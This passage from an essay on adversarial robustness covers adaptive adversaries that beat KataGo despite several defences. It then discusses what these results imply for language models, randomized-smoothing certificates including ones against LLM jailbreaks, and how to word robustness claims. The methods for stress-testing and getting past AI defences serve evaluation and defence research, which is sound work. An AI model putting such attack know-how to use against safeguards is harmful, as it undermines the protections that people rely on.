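In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which this cyclic attack had already begun. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the newer networks. After further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the other two alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary in turn. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which works mainly on local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

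| Defence | Win rate of an older adversary | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Practice from cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 81% at 512 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

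More training on cyclic positions did not solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. The developers added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

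The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary in the table that won 81% of games against the nine-round network won only 4% when the network had 4,096 visits, and training the adversary further did not help. But the final adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of games against the same network at 65,536 visits. If the researchers had tried only the first adversary, they might have concluded that extra search made the network safe, but resisting one adaptive attack doesn't show that a network will resist another.

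In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer offers an explanation. Rings of stones can differ in size, the space inside them, the strength of the stones they surround, and many other ways, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. These rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. An adversary needs to find only one combination that works, and training KataGo against that one leaves the others for an adversary to try. Humans easily see that the variants are the same kind of threat.

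One successful attack, which did not involve rings, induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. The developer found that changing this rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions, presumably because the rule almost never matters in normal play. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but won less often against deeper search.

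### Later results in Go

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) have since reduced the weakness by alternating conventional and transformer blocks in one network. An adversary program's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. Judging by the earlier defences, an adversary trained specifically against this network might do considerably better.

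The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026. Wang, Tseng and their colleagues tested only older networks, so the win rates above don't apply directly to the new ones.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). His win doesn't seem to be another adversarial attack. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin used a long standard opening to leave KataGo less room to catch up.

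A month later, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that deliberately weak-looking, chaotic play could beat the best Go programs, even after giving them nine stones. This style of play resembles the cyclic attack, and Wang and colleagues' expert had also beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. But Ke's remark isn't a test of the 2026 networks.

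### What carries over to reasoning models

The KataGo results show that high average performance, deep search and a perfect record against known attacks do not together guarantee resistance to new ones. One well-documented counterexample is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show how often other systems with these strengths are vulnerable to new attacks.

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because an opponent can make only legal moves and becoming harder to exploit doesn't conflict with playing well. A language model accepts almost any text, so an attacker has far more options. But an adversary in Go makes many moves in each game, and the researchers could query a copy of the program throughout a long training run. An attacker with a few attempts at a closed language model has far fewer chances to find a weakness. The Go win rates therefore can't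 be used as estimates for language models, although Obadinma and Zhu used a trained search for confusing names and found a similar gap between random and adversarial tests in them.

### Evidence that supports a wider claim

A test can support conclusions beyond its own examples. If several families of disturbance cause failures through the same mechanism, testers can study that mechanism to predict the effect of a new family. Margin is one candidate, since *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* found that it predicted failures under several kinds of edit. If a new edit barely changes the scores of the competing answers and the margins are wide, testers have good reason to expect few flips.

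KataGo shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Most of the reliable attacks exploited rings of stones. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed only in the stone that completed the ring. The difference in activity was concentrated in a few channels of one layer, and training on cyclic positions had changed the same channels. Testers who understand this mechanism know to vary the ring's size, position and contents, but that knowledge would not have led them to the attack with the two gifted stones, which depended on a different flaw.

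Agreement between tests is also less informative if they tend to make the same errors. In Rhodes's study, when all four models classified a condition as decidable, they were right 97% of the time on text from regulations, where their biases differed. They were right only 83% of the time on the credit agent's rules, where all four were biased towards "decidable". Ten tests that use the same model to write edits, check them and grade the answers could similarly all miss the same problem.

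Held-out families provide more direct evidence and are also the fair test of recovery training, but the number of families matters as well as the number of questions. If a model passes tests on ten held-out families drawn at random from those it will meet, then with 95% confidence it would fail on at most 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, of the families it will meet. Lowering this bound to 5% would take 59 families without a failure, however many questions each contains. In practice, the sample isn't random, because testers choose families that they can think of and generate easily. Attackers don't choose families at random either.

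### What formal certificates cover

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation in a defined set can change an answer. It covers even the perturbations in that set that nobody has tried, so evaluators don't need to guess which of them an adversary will find.

The most scalable method is randomized smoothing, which researchers developed for images. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the size of the guaranteed region as

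radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower confidence limit on the leading answer's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper confidence limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. No input change shorter than 0.64 can alter the majority answer, whatever the attacker knows about the model.

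The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original model. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample. A wrong answer can also receive a certificate if it is stable.

Certifying a larger radius takes many more noisy copies of the input. If σ = 0.5 and the model gives the same answer for every copy, 100 copies certify a radius of about 0.75 with 99.9% confidence, while 100,000 copies certify about 1.9. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that certificates usually require tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input. It examines how the radius depends on the number of copies so that fewer can be used, and demonstrates certified protection against attacks hidden in images. Its guarantee doesn't cover changes to the accompanying text.

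Text needs a different method. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so adding normally distributed noise to a token has no clear meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) describes earlier work that instead replaces randomly chosen words with a blank.

In a simple version, a question has 20 words and the model sees a random 4 of them in each copy. Changing one word can affect only the 20% of copies that show it, so an answer with more than 70% of the votes is guaranteed to keep more than half after any one-word change. Changing two words can affect about 37% of the copies, so a certificate for two words requires more than 87% of the votes. Changing three words can affect 51%, so even a unanimous vote is not enough for a three-word certificate.

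This method suits reasoning problems badly, because nobody can work out what Maya pays from four words of the question. Showing more words doesn't help, because once half are visible, changing one word can affect half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote can't certify the answer. A paraphrase that changes most of the sentence is also far outside what the guarantee covers.

*CluCERT* filters the input and computes the certificate for the filtered version, to try to get stronger guarantees with less computation. It still describes the use of randomized smoothing for text as limited, and earlier methods as computationally heavy because they run the language model so many times. Written reasoning adds to that computation. With 10,000 votes and 5,000 tokens of reasoning per vote, certifying one answer would take 50 million tokens.

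As of 2025 and 2026, certification can provide guarantees for language models against small, precisely defined changes, but it takes too much computation to be practical for long written reasoning under free rewording. It is most useful where the input has a fixed form and the possible changes are easy to list.

### Wording a justified claim

A claim should make it possible for a reader to tell which uses the evidence covers. Here is an example for a hypothetical model that passed a paraphrase test:

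> We tested version 2.1 of Model M on GSM8K arithmetic problems that it had solved in all eight unedited runs, with reasoning on, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 8,000 tokens. We estimate with 95% confidence that paraphrasing such a problem by changing at most 30% of the words leads to a wrong answer in no more than 1% of cases. We randomly chose 300 of these problems and one paraphrase of each, and the model answered each paraphrase once, with no failures. We fixed the paraphrases before running the model and did not search for harmful ones. The estimate does not cover larger or combined edits, other kinds of edit, errors inside the reasoning, longer tasks, or attackers.

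This specifies the system, the task, the perturbation family and its strength, what an attacker could know, the limit on failures, and the exclusions. With these details, another team could repeat the test, and a user could check whether a planned use falls within its scope.

The claim "Model M is robust to rewording, so users can rely on its answers" would be too broad. It omits the 30% limit and extends the result to people who search for a harmful wording. It also leaves out how the problems were chosen. If the model solves only 80% of GSM8K problems reliably enough to enter the test, the evidence doesn't cover the other 20%, and the overall error rate on paraphrased problems could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8%.

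A claim about attackers should also state how they searched and how much computation they used. For the KataGo network that trained through nine rounds, one could justifiably claim that a specified adversary, after about 1,400 GPU-days of training, won 4% of games at 4,096 visits. That claim would remain true even if other attacks succeeded. The claim that the network is immune to cyclic attacks is false, because another adversary beat it in 42% of games at 16 times as many visits.
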